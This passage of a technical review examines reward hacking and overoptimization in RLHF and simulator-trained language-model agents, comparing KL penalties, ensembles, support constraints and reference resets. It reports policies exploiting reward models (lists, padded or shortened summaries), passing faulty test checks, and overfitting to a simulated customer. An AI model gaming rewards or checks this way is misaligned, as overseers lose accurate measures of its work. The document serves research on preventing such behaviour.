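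In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used this design to test KL penalties and ensembles separately and together. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters and the gold model 7 billion. The smaller reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters and learned from responses to 46,000 prompts. In the main experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels because human annotators disagree about that often. Each ensemble had five reward models that started from the same pretrained network and trained on the same data, but differed in the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the examples.

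Coste and colleagues combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The last of these is an uncertainty penalty like those for learned environments. The following made-up scores show how the rules differ:

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.1 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.8, 1.8, 1.8, 1.8, 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
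| Poor, overrated by one model | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Poor, overrated by all | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The mean ranks the second response above the good one, while the other two rules rank it below. No rule corrects the third.

The policies trained for 3,000 steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. With a single reward model and noisy labels, a KL penalty stopped over-optimization only at a coefficient of 0.2, which significantly lowered the final gold score. With the lowest score or the variance penalty, a coefficient of 0.01 stopped over-optimization and barely lowered the final gold score. Without a KL penalty, these two rules reduced over-optimization and gave better final scores than a single reward model, but the gold score eventually declined.

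The ensemble's disagreement helps explain the result. When the policy trained on the mean score with noisy labels, the variance among the five models grew about 2.5-fold, so the policy was moving toward responses on which they disagreed. With a variance penalty of weight 0.1, the variance grew by only about 20%.

The benefit of so small a KL penalty is harder to explain. With a coefficient of 0.2, the closed-form solution multiplies a response's probability relative to the reference by e⁵, or about 150, for each additional point of reward. At 0.01 the factor is e¹⁰⁰, so the penalty hardly restricts the final policy. The small penalty probably works by slowing the policy's drift over a limited number of training steps, so a longer run might need a larger coefficient.

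The experiment's random label noise favored ensembles. A habit that human raters share, such as preferring longer answers, would push all the reward models toward overrating the same kind of response, whereas randomly flipped labels do not. As in the BRAC experiments, the researchers also tuned on the measure they reported, choosing each method's KL coefficient by its gold score.

### When all the reward models agree

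Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data for two of their three tasks and reached a more negative conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. They compared "finetune ensembles", whose members share a pretrained network as in Coste and colleagues' work, with "pretrain ensembles", whose members each start from a different pretrained network.

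All 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. On a summarization task, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models' scores differed much more on the responses that optimization produced. When each model selected the best of 16 responses, two models with different pretraining selected different responses more than half the time. Models that shared pretraining also shared more errors, so they scored each other's selections too highly.

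Picking the best of 64 summaries with the largest reward models gave these win rates against the reference policy, according to a still larger reward model:

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Finetune ensemble, mean score | 87.3% |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean score | 90.0% |

In reinforcement learning, pretrain ensembles also gave the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence. The evaluator's score still fell in many runs with a single model, in some with finetune ensembles, and in the fewest with pretrain ensembles. Evaluation with a separate language model that had not seen the preference data revealed more reward hacking than this evaluator. An evaluator trained on the same comparisons as the reward models can therefore miss errors it shares with them.

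Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean made little difference, and the plain mean usually performed best or close to it. Most of the gain in these experiments therefore came from averaging different models rather than from penalizing their disagreement.

Disagreement is also meaningless if the models use different zero points. Training on comparisons fixes only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so one model may score two responses 2 and 1 while another scores them 12 and 11. An uncertainty penalty would be large here even though the models' preferences are identical. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this problem with an extra training term that pulls the sum of each pair's scores toward zero.

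They found several hacks that even pretrain ensembles did not prevent:

- Trained to be helpful, the policy wrote about half its answers as lists. In the preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers had this format.
- Trained on summary quality, it wrote summaries twice as long and copied longer passages from the source.
- Trained for factual accuracy, it wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which gave it fewer chances to be wrong.

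All members of each ensemble rewarded these changes, so disagreement between members did not help detect them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for responses that are hard to tell apart, but underestimate it for responses far from the training data.

Training a whole network for each ensemble member takes a lot of compute, and pretraining each one separately takes more. To get diversity with less compute, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained five sets of LoRA matrices on one pretrained network in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the pretrained network unchanged and trains small matrices that adjust its layers. The training objective also rewarded differences among the five sets, which they measured by stacking the matrices and summing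 the singular values. This sum is small if the five sets are near copies of one another.

Disagreement in an ordinary LoRA ensemble rose quickly early in training and then no longer separated good responses from over-optimized ones, while disagreement in the diverse ensemble rose gradually as the policy moved away from the reference. A policy trained on the diverse ensemble's mean score still over-optimized, but subtracting the standard deviation from the mean stopped the over-optimization in a summarization task with four random seeds. This is better evidence for penalizing disagreement than Eisenstein and colleagues found, though it comes from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy scored by a gold model. The method also kept a KL penalty. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty penalty can be too conservative about good responses close to the training data.

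In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) followed Coste and colleagues' procedure with newer models and kept their KL coefficient of 0.01. They trained a reward model with eight parallel subnetworks per layer, then merged these into one by a weighted average, so scoring a response takes no more computation than with an ordinary reward model. Versions that used four or six specialized subnetworks per token generally achieved higher gold scores than ensembles of four separate models. But their gold scores still peaked and then declined, so a coefficient of 0.01 did not eliminate over-optimization. Two details weaken the comparison. The gold model was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, an arrangement that hid some reward hacking from Eisenstein and colleagues. The reward models were also weak. On a standard dataset, the ordinary one chose the more helpful response only 44.6% of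 the time, which is worse than guessing.

### Penalizing only what the reward data leave out

A KL penalty applies even to responses that the reward model judges well. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, replace distance from the reference policy with a support constraint on the reward model's training data. In their terms, the behavior policy is the distribution of next tokens in the responses that the reward model learned from. Their method, behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), works as follows:

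1. Train the reward model to predict the next token in its own training data as well as to score responses. One network does both, so the extra cost is small.
2. During reinforcement learning, check each token that the policy writes. If the behavior policy gives it a probability above 0.0001, treat it as supported.
3. After a supported token, update the value function as usual. After an unsupported one, set the value to a constant below any value that a real response could have.
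4. Update the policy with PPO on these values.

Dai and colleagues prove that training with the idealized version of the method, which uses the exact behavior policy, converges to the best policy within that policy's support.

They first checked whether support predicts the reward model's accuracy. They collected responses from ordinary PPO training and paired each with the initial policy's response to the same prompt. When every token was supported, the reward model agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of pairs in three runs. When at least one token was unsupported, it agreed on 58% to 62%. The share of responses with unsupported tokens grew during training.

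The main experiments used a 7-billion-parameter policy, an 8-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of three sizes. BSPO's gold score kept rising with all three reward-model sizes and ended highest, while most of the other methods, including ensembles of four reward models, over-optimized. Policies with a KL penalty began to over-optimize at smaller divergences than BSPO reached without over-optimizing. This supports the argument that distance from the reference poorly predicts where the reward model is reliable.

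A further test replaced the gold model with GPT-4o as judge and used a reward model trained on an existing preference dataset. The table gives each policy's win rate against the initial policy:

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without a safeguard | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Lowest score in an ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

This test did not include a KL penalty. The results also depend somewhat on the threshold. Thresholds from 0.0001 to 0.000001 worked well, while 0.001 and 0.0000001 slowed improvement.

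BSPO relies on the reward model being right about the responses its data cover. This matters for the lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found. About 8% of the answers in their preference data were lists, so a support constraint would probably allow a policy to write lists every time. An ensemble would not penalize them either, because its members agreed about them. If the reference policy also wrote lists 8% of the time, a KL penalty would apply, but raising the share to 50% would add only 0.61 nats. That would reduce the reward by 0.006 at a coefficient of 0.01 and by 0.12 at 0.2. If lists raise the score by more than the penalty, only a better reward model will remove the incentive to write them.

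Dai and colleagues note that the reward model's data may contain no suitable response to an unfamiliar prompt. BSPO also evaluates one token at a time, so a long series of individually plausible tokens could still produce a response unlike any in the data.

### Reward hacking at a small divergence

Offline preference optimization trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The best-known example, direct preference optimization (DPO), has a KL penalty built into its loss. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, prove that several such methods can fail even when a good policy lies close to the initial model.

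In their example, the initial model gives three responses equal probability. The dataset contains many comparisons involving the best response but very few involving a poor one. Human choices are noisy, so if the poor response's reward is 1 lower than the best's, it still wins about 27% of comparisons between them. If it wins the only comparison in which it appears, DPO raises its probability as if the evidence were reliable. The KL penalty cannot correct this, because the initial model gives the poor response the same probability as the well-tested one.

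Rashidinejad and Tian prove that, for DPO at every positive KL coefficient, there are cases in which the trained policy has at least about a 10% chance of falling short of the best available one by more than 0.15 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. The same holds for χPO, a method with a stricter divergence penalty, at coefficients up to 1/3. A second theorem covers cases in which a good response loses its few comparisons by chance and training makes a strong initial model worse.

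These proofs concern small artificial problems and methods that train directly on comparisons, so they do not show how often RLHF with PPO fails. They also depend on a mismatch between the comparisons and the initial model. Rashidinejad and Tian point out that an earlier guarantee for χPO assumes the initial model wrote the compared responses. A developer who relies on a divergence penalty therefore has good reason to collect comparisons of the reference policy's responses.

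Even with a perfect match, a KL penalty limits only how much the rate of hacking can change. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes this point about answer-checking programs that sometimes accept wrong answers. The penalty depends on the two policies' probabilities and not on which answers are correct, so the hacking rate can rise or fall within that limit. It is certain to stay low only if the reference rarely hacks and the divergence is small.

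The limit is loose at the divergences common in practice. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's responses exploit the reward. A divergence of 0.1 nats per response allows this share to rise to about 8%, and 1 nat allows about 36%. At 4.6 nats (ln 100), every response can exploit the reward. The over-optimized policies in Zhai and colleagues' summarization experiments were roughly 50 to 100 nats from the reference.

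### Verifiable rewards and the case against KL

Much recent training uses verifiable rewards, which a program computes by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running code against tests. The main reason for staying near the reference policy is that a learned reward model becomes less reliable on unfamiliar responses. That reason doesn't apply to a correct checking program, which accepts an unusual proof or algorithm as readily as a familiar one. A KL penalty then mainly discourages the policy from finding new solutions.

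A program that grades outputs can still be wrong, but its mistakes have little to do with how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. Tests that accept code that only prints the expected outputs will do so whether or not the reference policy would have written that code. Running the same tests five times gives five identical results, so there is no disagreement to penalize. Fixing the tests or adding independent ones addresses the problem.

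*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes noisy checks of this kind, and its equations show how a KL penalty can work against improvement. It considers a simplified penalty that depends only on the total share of bad answers. If ℓ is the log-odds of a bad answer under the policy and ℓ_ref is the log-odds under the reference, the penalty changes ℓ at a rate of −λ(ℓ − ℓ_ref), so it always pulls the policy toward the reference's error rate. When the reference is wrong half the time, the penalty lowers the policy's error rate if a faulty check has pushed it to 90%, but raises it at the same rate in log-odds if training has reduced it to 10%.

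Some developers have therefore dropped the KL penalty. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets its coefficient to zero when training agents that use tools over many turns and receive rewards from fixed rules. The method limits each update instead. For every batch, it calculates how much more or less likely each turn should become than it was under the policy that generated the batch. The push toward this target shrinks as the policy approaches it and reverses if the policy overshoots.

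A setting ρ limits how far away the target can be. With ρ = 0.1, for example, a turn's average probability per token should change by a factor of at most 1.5. The limit stabilizes training but, like BREMEN's short steps, does not keep the policy near its starting point, because ten such changes in the same direction could multiply a probability by 58.

In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue for keeping a small KL penalty. At NVIDIA, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic and instruction following, all with rewards that a program can compute. Their algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If the policy always writes nearly the same answer, the rewards hardly differ and it learns little.

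Without a KL penalty, the variety of the policy's outputs dropped sharply early in training. Liu and colleagues used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.0001 and a change to GRPO's update rule that lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster, each of which reduced this problem. At this coefficient, even 100 nats of divergence would subtract only 0.01 from the training objective. The penalty could hardly deter reward hacking, so the best reasons to use it are to preserve output variety and keep training stable.

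Verifiable rewards can also be incomplete. In the third stage of training, responses suddenly grew longer because the model repeated its answers and failed to stop. The KL penalty did not prevent this, so the researchers added a penalty for responses that did not end properly.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the case for dropping the KL penalty often applies to base models, which have not been fine-tuned, whereas their own model could already reason coherently. Zou and colleagues also set the penalty's coefficient to zero, but for a 30-billion-parameter model already trained to reason, so not all later practice fits this distinction. Neither team tested whether the penalty affects how often a policy exploits faulty checks.

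### Resetting the reference policy

In long training runs with a fixed reference, the policy diverges further from the reference as it improves, and the KL penalty can come to dominate the updates. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and reset the optimizer's running averages of past updates when validation scores fell or stopped improving.

The clearest evidence for resets comes from the first two training stages. Performance on programming problems dropped suddenly when the first stage was continued unchanged, but after a reset, it kept improving with the same settings. Later resets coincided with new data, changed rewards or more samples per problem, so the separate effect of each change is unknown. The final model gained 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 in logic puzzles over the model it started from, though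 part of the puzzle gain came from learning the required answer format.

In theory, resetting the reference policy between stages has the same effect as lowering the KL coefficient. A stage trained to its optimum multiplies the reference's probabilities by exp(R/λ), where R is the reward and λ is the coefficient, so k stages multiply the original reference's probabilities by exp(kR/λ). Five stages with a coefficient of 0.1 should therefore end at the same policy as one stage with a coefficient of 0.02.

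*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested this prediction with a learned reward model. With resets, the reward model's scores were roughly in the range achieved without them, as the theory suggests, but true reward was significantly higher. The researchers conclude that the final optimum cannot explain the difference, and that the path taken during training matters.

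Resetting the reference is also risky if the policy has already learned to exploit the reward. Suppose the original reference exploits it in 1% of responses. A policy that does so in every response has a KL divergence of at least 4.6 nats from that reference. If the developer resets the reference when the rate has reached 30%, this minimum falls to 1.2 nats, and the penalty also discourages a return to 1%. A developer who resets after real quality has fallen should therefore use a copy of the policy from before the decline.

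## Choosing a safeguard for language-model agents trained in simulators

A language-model agent may browse websites, call tools or talk to customers over many turns. Its simulator has to predict the next page, tool output or reply as well as the reward. It can therefore make transition errors, which cannot occur when the task is to write a single response. The choice of safeguard depends heavily on where the logs used to train the simulator came from.

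### Three policies that are easy to confuse

The behavior policy collected the logs used to train the simulator. The reference policy is a frozen copy of the model that reinforcement learning starts from, and the trained policy starts out identical to it. Robot methods such as BRAC compute the KL penalty against a clone of the behavior policy, whereas language-model training computes it against the reference policy. A penalty against the reference policy keeps the agent in situations the simulator models accurately only if the reference policy acts much like the behavior policy.

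Often it does not. In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a simulator for a benchmark of realistic websites on 4,800 runs by leading agents from a public leaderboard, another strong agent and a random policy. They then used the simulator to train three other language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text simulators, describes other sources of logs, including runs of GPT-4o, a million automatically gathered web sessions, and dialogues in which one language model played the user, the agent and the environment.

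The survey also cites single-step accuracy of about 99% in structured text environments for simulators trained on GPT-4o's runs. That accuracy may not hold for a smaller model that tries actions GPT-4o never took. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) reports that language models misjudge the effects of actions absent from the logs. In one of its tasks, where the simulator does not know the other players' moves, an agent succeeded more often in games simulated by fine-tuned models and GPT-6-Sol than in the real game engine.

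Suppose an agent has to cancel an order on a shop's website. It can go through the account menu or type the address of a cancellation page.

| | Account menu | Typed address |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the behavior policy | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Probability under the reference policy | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Predicted success | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Real success | 0.8 | 0.1 |

With a KL penalty to the reference policy and a coefficient of 0.1, the best policy types the address 96% of the time and succeeds outside the simulator only 13% of the time. A larger coefficient hardly helps, because even a perfect copy of the reference succeeds only 17% of the time. Always using the menu has a KL divergence of 2.30 nats from the reference, compared with 0.11 for always typing the address, so the penalty favors the action that the simulator had the least training data for. With the same coefficient but a KL penalty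 to the behavior policy, the agent uses the menu 99.7% of the time and succeeds in 80% of its runs.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, treat the behavior policy that produced the logs as unknown, because a log can mix several models, prompts and agent versions. This also rules out a common way to evaluate a new policy from old runs, which weights each run by how much likelier its actions are under the new policy than under the behavior policy. Even when these probabilities are known, the weights can grow exponentially with the number of turns, so a ratio of 1.5 per turn gives a weight of about 3,300 after 20 turns.

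### Wording and actions

Language-model training adds up the KL penalty token by token, but a simulator mostly responds to what the agent does. If the action is the tool call that a program extracts from the agent's text, the divergence for a whole turn splits exactly into two parts:

KL(turn) = KL(action) + average KL(wording, given the action)

Suppose a single token decides whether the agent deletes a record or archives it, and training raises the probability of deleting from 5% to 95%. This change adds 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.05) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.95), or about 2.65 nats, to the KL divergence from the original policy. Rephrasing a 100-token explanation adds 5 nats if each token contributes 0.05, though the simulator may react to both versions of the explanation in the same way.

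A limit of 5 nats per turn would therefore allow the switch to deleting. A limit of 2 nats would prevent it, but would also prevent much harmless rephrasing. Some training code divides the divergence by the number of tokens, which makes the switch look even smaller. In a 100-token turn, the switch averages 0.027 nats per token, about half as much as the rephrasing.

A penalty on the extracted action would not depend on wording. Computing it exactly is impossible in practice, because the developer would have to add up the probabilities of every text that leads to the same tool call. Sampling gives an estimate but requires many extra turns from the reference policy. If the reference deletes the record 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that 20 samples contain no deletion, which makes the estimated divergence infinite.

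Applying the penalty only to the tokens of the tool call takes less computation, but it can miss the change in behavior altogether. The reference's probabilities depend on the reasoning that the trained policy has just written. If that reasoning ends with a decision to delete the record, the reference may give the deletion a 90% probability. A trained policy at 95% then incurs a penalty of only 0.02 nats, even though the reference would rarely have produced that decision on its own. Penalizing the whole turn avoids this problem because it includes the reasoning, but it also penalizes differences in wording.

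A support constraint on extracted actions is more practical. The developer only has to check whether the logs contain similar calls in similar states, and can ignore the agent's explanations. The check should group calls by meaning, since a search for "red shoes size 9" and one for "size 9 red shoes" are the same action.

None of this works when the agent talks to a simulated person, because the agent's wording is then part of its action. The agent could learn which phrases make the simulated customer more helpful without changing any of its tool calls.

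### DreamGym: training with little or no real interaction

DreamGym, the system that Chen and colleagues built at Meta, uses a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter language model as its simulator. At each turn, the simulator receives the task, the history of the run and a few similar steps from a store of past experience. It writes out its reasoning, then predicts the next state and the reward, which is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. The same model invents new tasks of intermediate difficulty.

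Chen and colleagues tested DreamGym on WebShop (a simulated online store), ALFWorld (household tasks in text) and WebArena (working copies of websites). The table shows real success rates averaged over three agent models.

| Training | Real steps by the agent | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, real environment | 80,000 | 64.4% | 72.0% | 6.5% |
| GRPO, simulator only | 0 | 63.8% | 66.5% | 11.7% |
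| GRPO, simulator, then real | 5,000 | 72.5% | 74.4% | 11.6% |
| PPO, real environment | 80,000 | 64.1% | 67.0% | 6.3% |
| PPO, simulator only | 0 | 61.2% | 61.3% | 11.8% |
| PPO, simulator, then real | 5,000 | 67.9% | 67.4% | 12.7% |

The figure of zero excludes the simulator's logs, which contained 3,600 runs for WebShop and 5,200 for ALFWorld. At about ten steps per run, that is roughly 36,000 and 52,000 real steps.

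On WebShop and ALFWorld, training in the simulator alone came close to real training but fell short in 10 of 12 comparisons. The largest gap was on ALFWorld, where Qwen-2.5-7B reached 79.8% with real GRPO training and 71.0% with simulator training alone. Exploitation of the simulator may explain some of the shortfall. Comparing each policy's success in the simulator with its success in the real environment would show how much. Adding a short phase of real training closed most of these gaps, and on WebShop the combination outperformed training from scratch with 80,000 real steps.

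The WebArena results are weaker evidence. The paper's text gives success rates above 30%, but its results table shows 9.1% to 14.5%. Training in the real environment was also badly handicapped because Chen and colleagues could run only four sessions at a time, and some runs failed to execute or received the wrong score.

An appendix gives a lower bound on how much one update in the simulator improves real return. Let π be the policy before the update and π′ the policy after it. Let δ be the largest KL divergence between the two in any state, and ε_R and ε_P the simulator's largest reward and transition errors over all states and actions. With rewards between 0 and R:

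J(π′) − J(π) ≥ estimated gain in the simulator − 4γR/(1 − γ)³ × δ − 2 × [ ε_R/(1 − γ) + 2γR/(1 − γ)² × ε_P ]

For γ = 0.9 and R = 1, a δ of 0.001 subtracts 3.6 and a transition error of 1% subtracts another 3.6. The theorem therefore guarantees an improvement outside the simulator only if the update gains more than 7.2 inside it, where the largest possible return is 10. As in the safe-horizon formula, the errors are worst cases consistent with the logs.

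The trust-region assumption, that δ is small, concerns successive policies, so many small updates can still take the agent far from the reference policy and the behavior policy, as with BREMEN. Chen and colleagues write that PPO and GRPO enforce the assumption through a soft KL penalty, but the KL term in the usual GRPO objective measures distance from the reference policy, so it does not limit the size of each update. They state no coefficient and take their settings from another project's code. DreamGym appears to use a KL penalty of unknown strength, and it has no uncertainty penalty.

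Its main protection is a better simulator. Without the retrieved examples, success fell from 63.9% to 59.2% on WebShop and from 13.3% to 9.7% on WebArena. Without the written reasoning, it fell to 55.8% and 7.3%. The store also takes in simulated steps during training, so the simulator could later retrieve one of its own mistakes as an example.

### LOGIGEN: overfitting to a simulated customer

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, trained customer-service agents with only the customer simulated. The agent's tool calls run on an actual database, and a program checks whether the final database matches the correct one, so the simulator cannot report a false success. The agent can still learn to draw extra hints or favorable replies from the particular model that plays the customer.

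To test for this, Zeng and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer, once with DeepSeek's temperature at 0.1 and once at 1.0. Temperature controls how random a model's output is. Two possible next words with probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1.0 would have probabilities of about 98% and 2% at 0.1. At the lower temperature, a phrase that usually draws a helpful reply does so almost every time, so the agent can rely on it.

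The agent trained with the predictable customer earned higher training rewards, and did so sooner. When GPT-4.1 played the customer on a separate benchmark, this agent's score on retail tasks peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The score did not fall when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer. The agent trained with the more random customer started lower but held steady or improved with GPT-4.1, and it eventually overtook the other agent.

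LOGIGEN has no uncertainty penalty, and Zeng and colleagues turn off behavior regularization by setting the coefficient of the KL term in its training objective to 0. They recommend more varied simulated customers, for example with several underlying models, different personalities and unexpected interruptions.

An uncertainty penalty based on repeated samples would probably have missed this problem, since a simulated customer sampled at a temperature of 0.1 gives nearly the same reply each time. Comparing replies from two different models would have been more likely to catch it. A token-level KL penalty might also have slowed the drift toward unusual phrasing, but a penalty on tool calls alone would have detected little.

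Their experiment is also relevant to LOGIGEN's main result, a success rate of 79.5% compared with 40.7% for the original Qwen model. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and that test, so the result cannot rule out some overfitting, even though the final agents trained at a temperature of 1.0, which worked well in the experiment.

### WoVR: moving the data toward the policy

In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained policies that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. Their simulator generates video of what the arm would do, and a classifier labels the video as a success or failure. The video may show the gripper lifting an object that the real gripper would have missed, and the policy then earns a reward for a failed grasp.

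WoVR has no KL penalty and no uncertainty penalty. It limits false successes in three other ways:

- Each new piece of video depends on the first frame of the run as well as the most recent ones, so that objects do not drift or vanish. In training, slight noise in the recent frames accustoms the model to its own imperfect output.
- Some rollouts start from real frames just before a critical moment, such as a grasp that the policy often gets wrong. The simulator then has far fewer frames in which to go astray before the part that matters.
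- After a first stage of training, the improved policy runs in the real environment, and Jiang and colleagues use these runs to update the simulator.

The table shows how much average success depended on who collected the runs. It covers two groups of ten simulated manipulation tasks, with an ordinary robot simulator used in place of the real world.

| Runs used to train the video model | Success |
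|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 50.0% |
| 1,500 by the initial policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 by the initial policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 by the initial policy and 1,000 by the improved one | 82.5% |

Another 1,000 runs by the improved policy added 6.7 points, compared with 1.7 for the same number by the initial policy. Before the update, success in the generated video kept rising while real success lagged behind. The two agreed better afterward. Starting every rollout from the beginning of the task lowered success from 82.5% to 79.7%.

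Here the initial policy was both the reference policy and the behavior policy, so a KL penalty to the reference would have kept the agent near the logs. Jiang and colleagues instead let the policy move away from the reference and collected new logs from the changed policy. They skipped the update with new logs on real robots to save effort. On a real Franka arm, average success over three tasks rose from 51% to 80%, and on a less precise arm from 16% to 29%. To broaden the logs, they collected runs from several stages of the initial policy's training.

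Developers of text agents can apply the same ideas by starting rollouts from logged transcripts just before the decisive turn, and by testing in the real environment the actions the agent chooses most often. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes two systems of this kind for agents that propose machine-learning research. A frozen language model predicts how well each proposal would work.

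WMRL runs some proposals at every training step and uses the results to rescale the simulator's predicted scores. The rescaling never changes their order, so it can correct exaggerated scores but can't fix a ranking that puts a bad proposal above a good one. LM2LM runs a few of the proposals with the highest predicted scores and adds the results to the records that the simulator reads. This checks the proposals whose scores are most likely to be overestimates, and it can change the ranking.

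### Uncertainty signals for text

No published experiment appears to have compared a KL penalty with an uncertainty penalty by training the same language-model agent in the same simulator. The closest evidence comes from the reward-model experiments, in which the environment was exact.

MOPO and MOReL compute uncertainty from numerical states. Liu and colleagues conclude that such techniques do not extend to free-form text. This is true of the formulas, but a text simulator offers several substitutes:

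| Signal | What it can detect | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the predicted tokens | Missing data, mixed with randomness and choice of words | Almost none |
| Similarity to the nearest logged step | Distance from the logs | One search per step |
| Repeated samples from one simulator | Missing data, mixed with randomness | One more prediction per sample |
| Several LoRA adapters on one network | Part of the uncertainty from missing data | Training each adapter, and one prediction from each |
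| Simulators built on different language models | Errors that the models do not share | Training and running each model |

Repeated sampling needs no new training but takes a lot of compute. A training step with 64 tasks, eight rollouts per task and ten turns per rollout requires 5,120 simulated replies, or 25,600 if each reply is sampled five times.

Full ensembles require more compute. *POETS* (2026) calls a plain ensemble of large language models computationally prohibitive and instead trains small adapters on the last layers of a shared network. However, its ensemble consists of policies, not simulators. Singh's results for ANYmal D are also a reason for caution about shared networks.

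A system like DreamGym can measure similarity to the logs with little extra computation, because it already searches its store for the steps most similar to the current one. DreamGym uses the similarity only to choose examples, but it could also end the rollout or reduce the reward when similarity is low. As with MOOSE, this would discourage some unfamiliar actions that the simulator predicts well.

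In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) tested three signals of error in video prediction, including the variation among repeated samples drawn with different random seeds. All three tracked the real error on about 9,000 held-out sequences from 200 control tasks. The raw signals were also high wherever a lot was moving, so Hansen and Wang divided them by the usual amount of motion. Text probably needs a similar correction, since samples have more room to differ when a whole page changes than when one line is added.

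Another problem is that replies can differ in wording but mean the same thing, such as "Your order is canceled" and "We have canceled your order." Comparing outcomes avoids this. Suppose the simulator continues a run five times and four continuations succeed. If success scores 1 and failure scores 0, the rules for combining reward models, which *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) also describes, apply directly. The mean is 0.8, the lowest value is 0, and the mean minus the variance is 0.64. Comparing outcomes requires finishing each run several times and, like MOPO's score, also penalizes harmless randomness.

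### A decision procedure

The four questions below draw on the evidence from robots, reward models and the systems above. Nobody appears to have tested a procedure that uses them together.

1. Who collected the logs? If they came from a language model whose probabilities the developer can compute, measure the KL penalty from that model. Otherwise, fine-tune a copy of the reference policy on the logged actions and use this clone. If new logs are affordable, run the reference policy itself in the real environment, so that the two policies match.
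2. Does the reference policy resemble the log collectors? Let it act in a few hundred logged states and count how often the logs contain a similar action in a similar state. The probability that the reference gives to logged actions is easier to compute but can mislead. A reference that divides its choices equally between a logged action and an unlogged one gives the logged action 50%, yet it leaves the logs every other turn.
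3. Does the uncertainty score rank the simulator's errors correctly on held-out real steps? The steps should include some from other policies, ideally from a partly trained agent. With 500 steps, find the 50 largest errors and count how many are among the 50 highest scores. A useless score would catch about five by chance. If it catches 35, a penalty has something to work with, but if it catches eight, changing the weight will not help.
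4. How far does the task require the agent to leave logged behavior? Look for the individual steps of a successful run, since the logs may contain all of them even if no single run succeeds. Poor results from imitation do not prove that the task needs new actions. On WebShop, fine-tuning on 20,000 real steps gave an average success rate of 33%, and training in DreamGym's simulator gave 64% with GRPO.

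Answering the third question requires a measure of error. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) converts the predicted and real text into vectors and counts the prediction as correct if they are close enough. This tolerates rephrasing but could overlook a small, crucial difference, such as a missing "out of stock" notice. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) proposes checking whether the agent would make the same decision after the predicted state as after the real one. That test would catch the missing notice if the notice would change the agent's decision, but the developer has to repeat it as the policy changes. The developer also has to check the predicted reward separately.

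The answers to the last three questions suggest a safeguard. In the table, the anchor is the policy the developer measures the KL penalty from, either the reference or a clone.

| Anchor resembles the log collectors | Score ranks errors well | Logs contain the necessary steps | Task needs unlogged steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | KL penalty or support constraint | Uncertainty penalty, with a weak KL penalty at most |
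| Yes | No | KL penalty or support constraint | Real runs by the improving policy, then a new simulator |
| No | Yes | Uncertainty penalty | Uncertainty penalty, with real runs where the score is high |
| No | No | Imitation of successful logged runs | New logs or training in the real environment |

In every case, running the agent in the real environment a few times during training will show whether its success there is diverging from its success in the simulator. If the simulator simulates a person, the test should use a different model to simulate that person.

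In the order-cancellation example, the reference policy fails the second question because it types the address in 90% of its turns, while that action appears in only 1 in 1,000 logged turns. Using the account menu works and already appears in the logs, so the task does not require new behavior. The developer can fine-tune a copy of the reference policy on the logs and compute the KL penalty relative to that copy.
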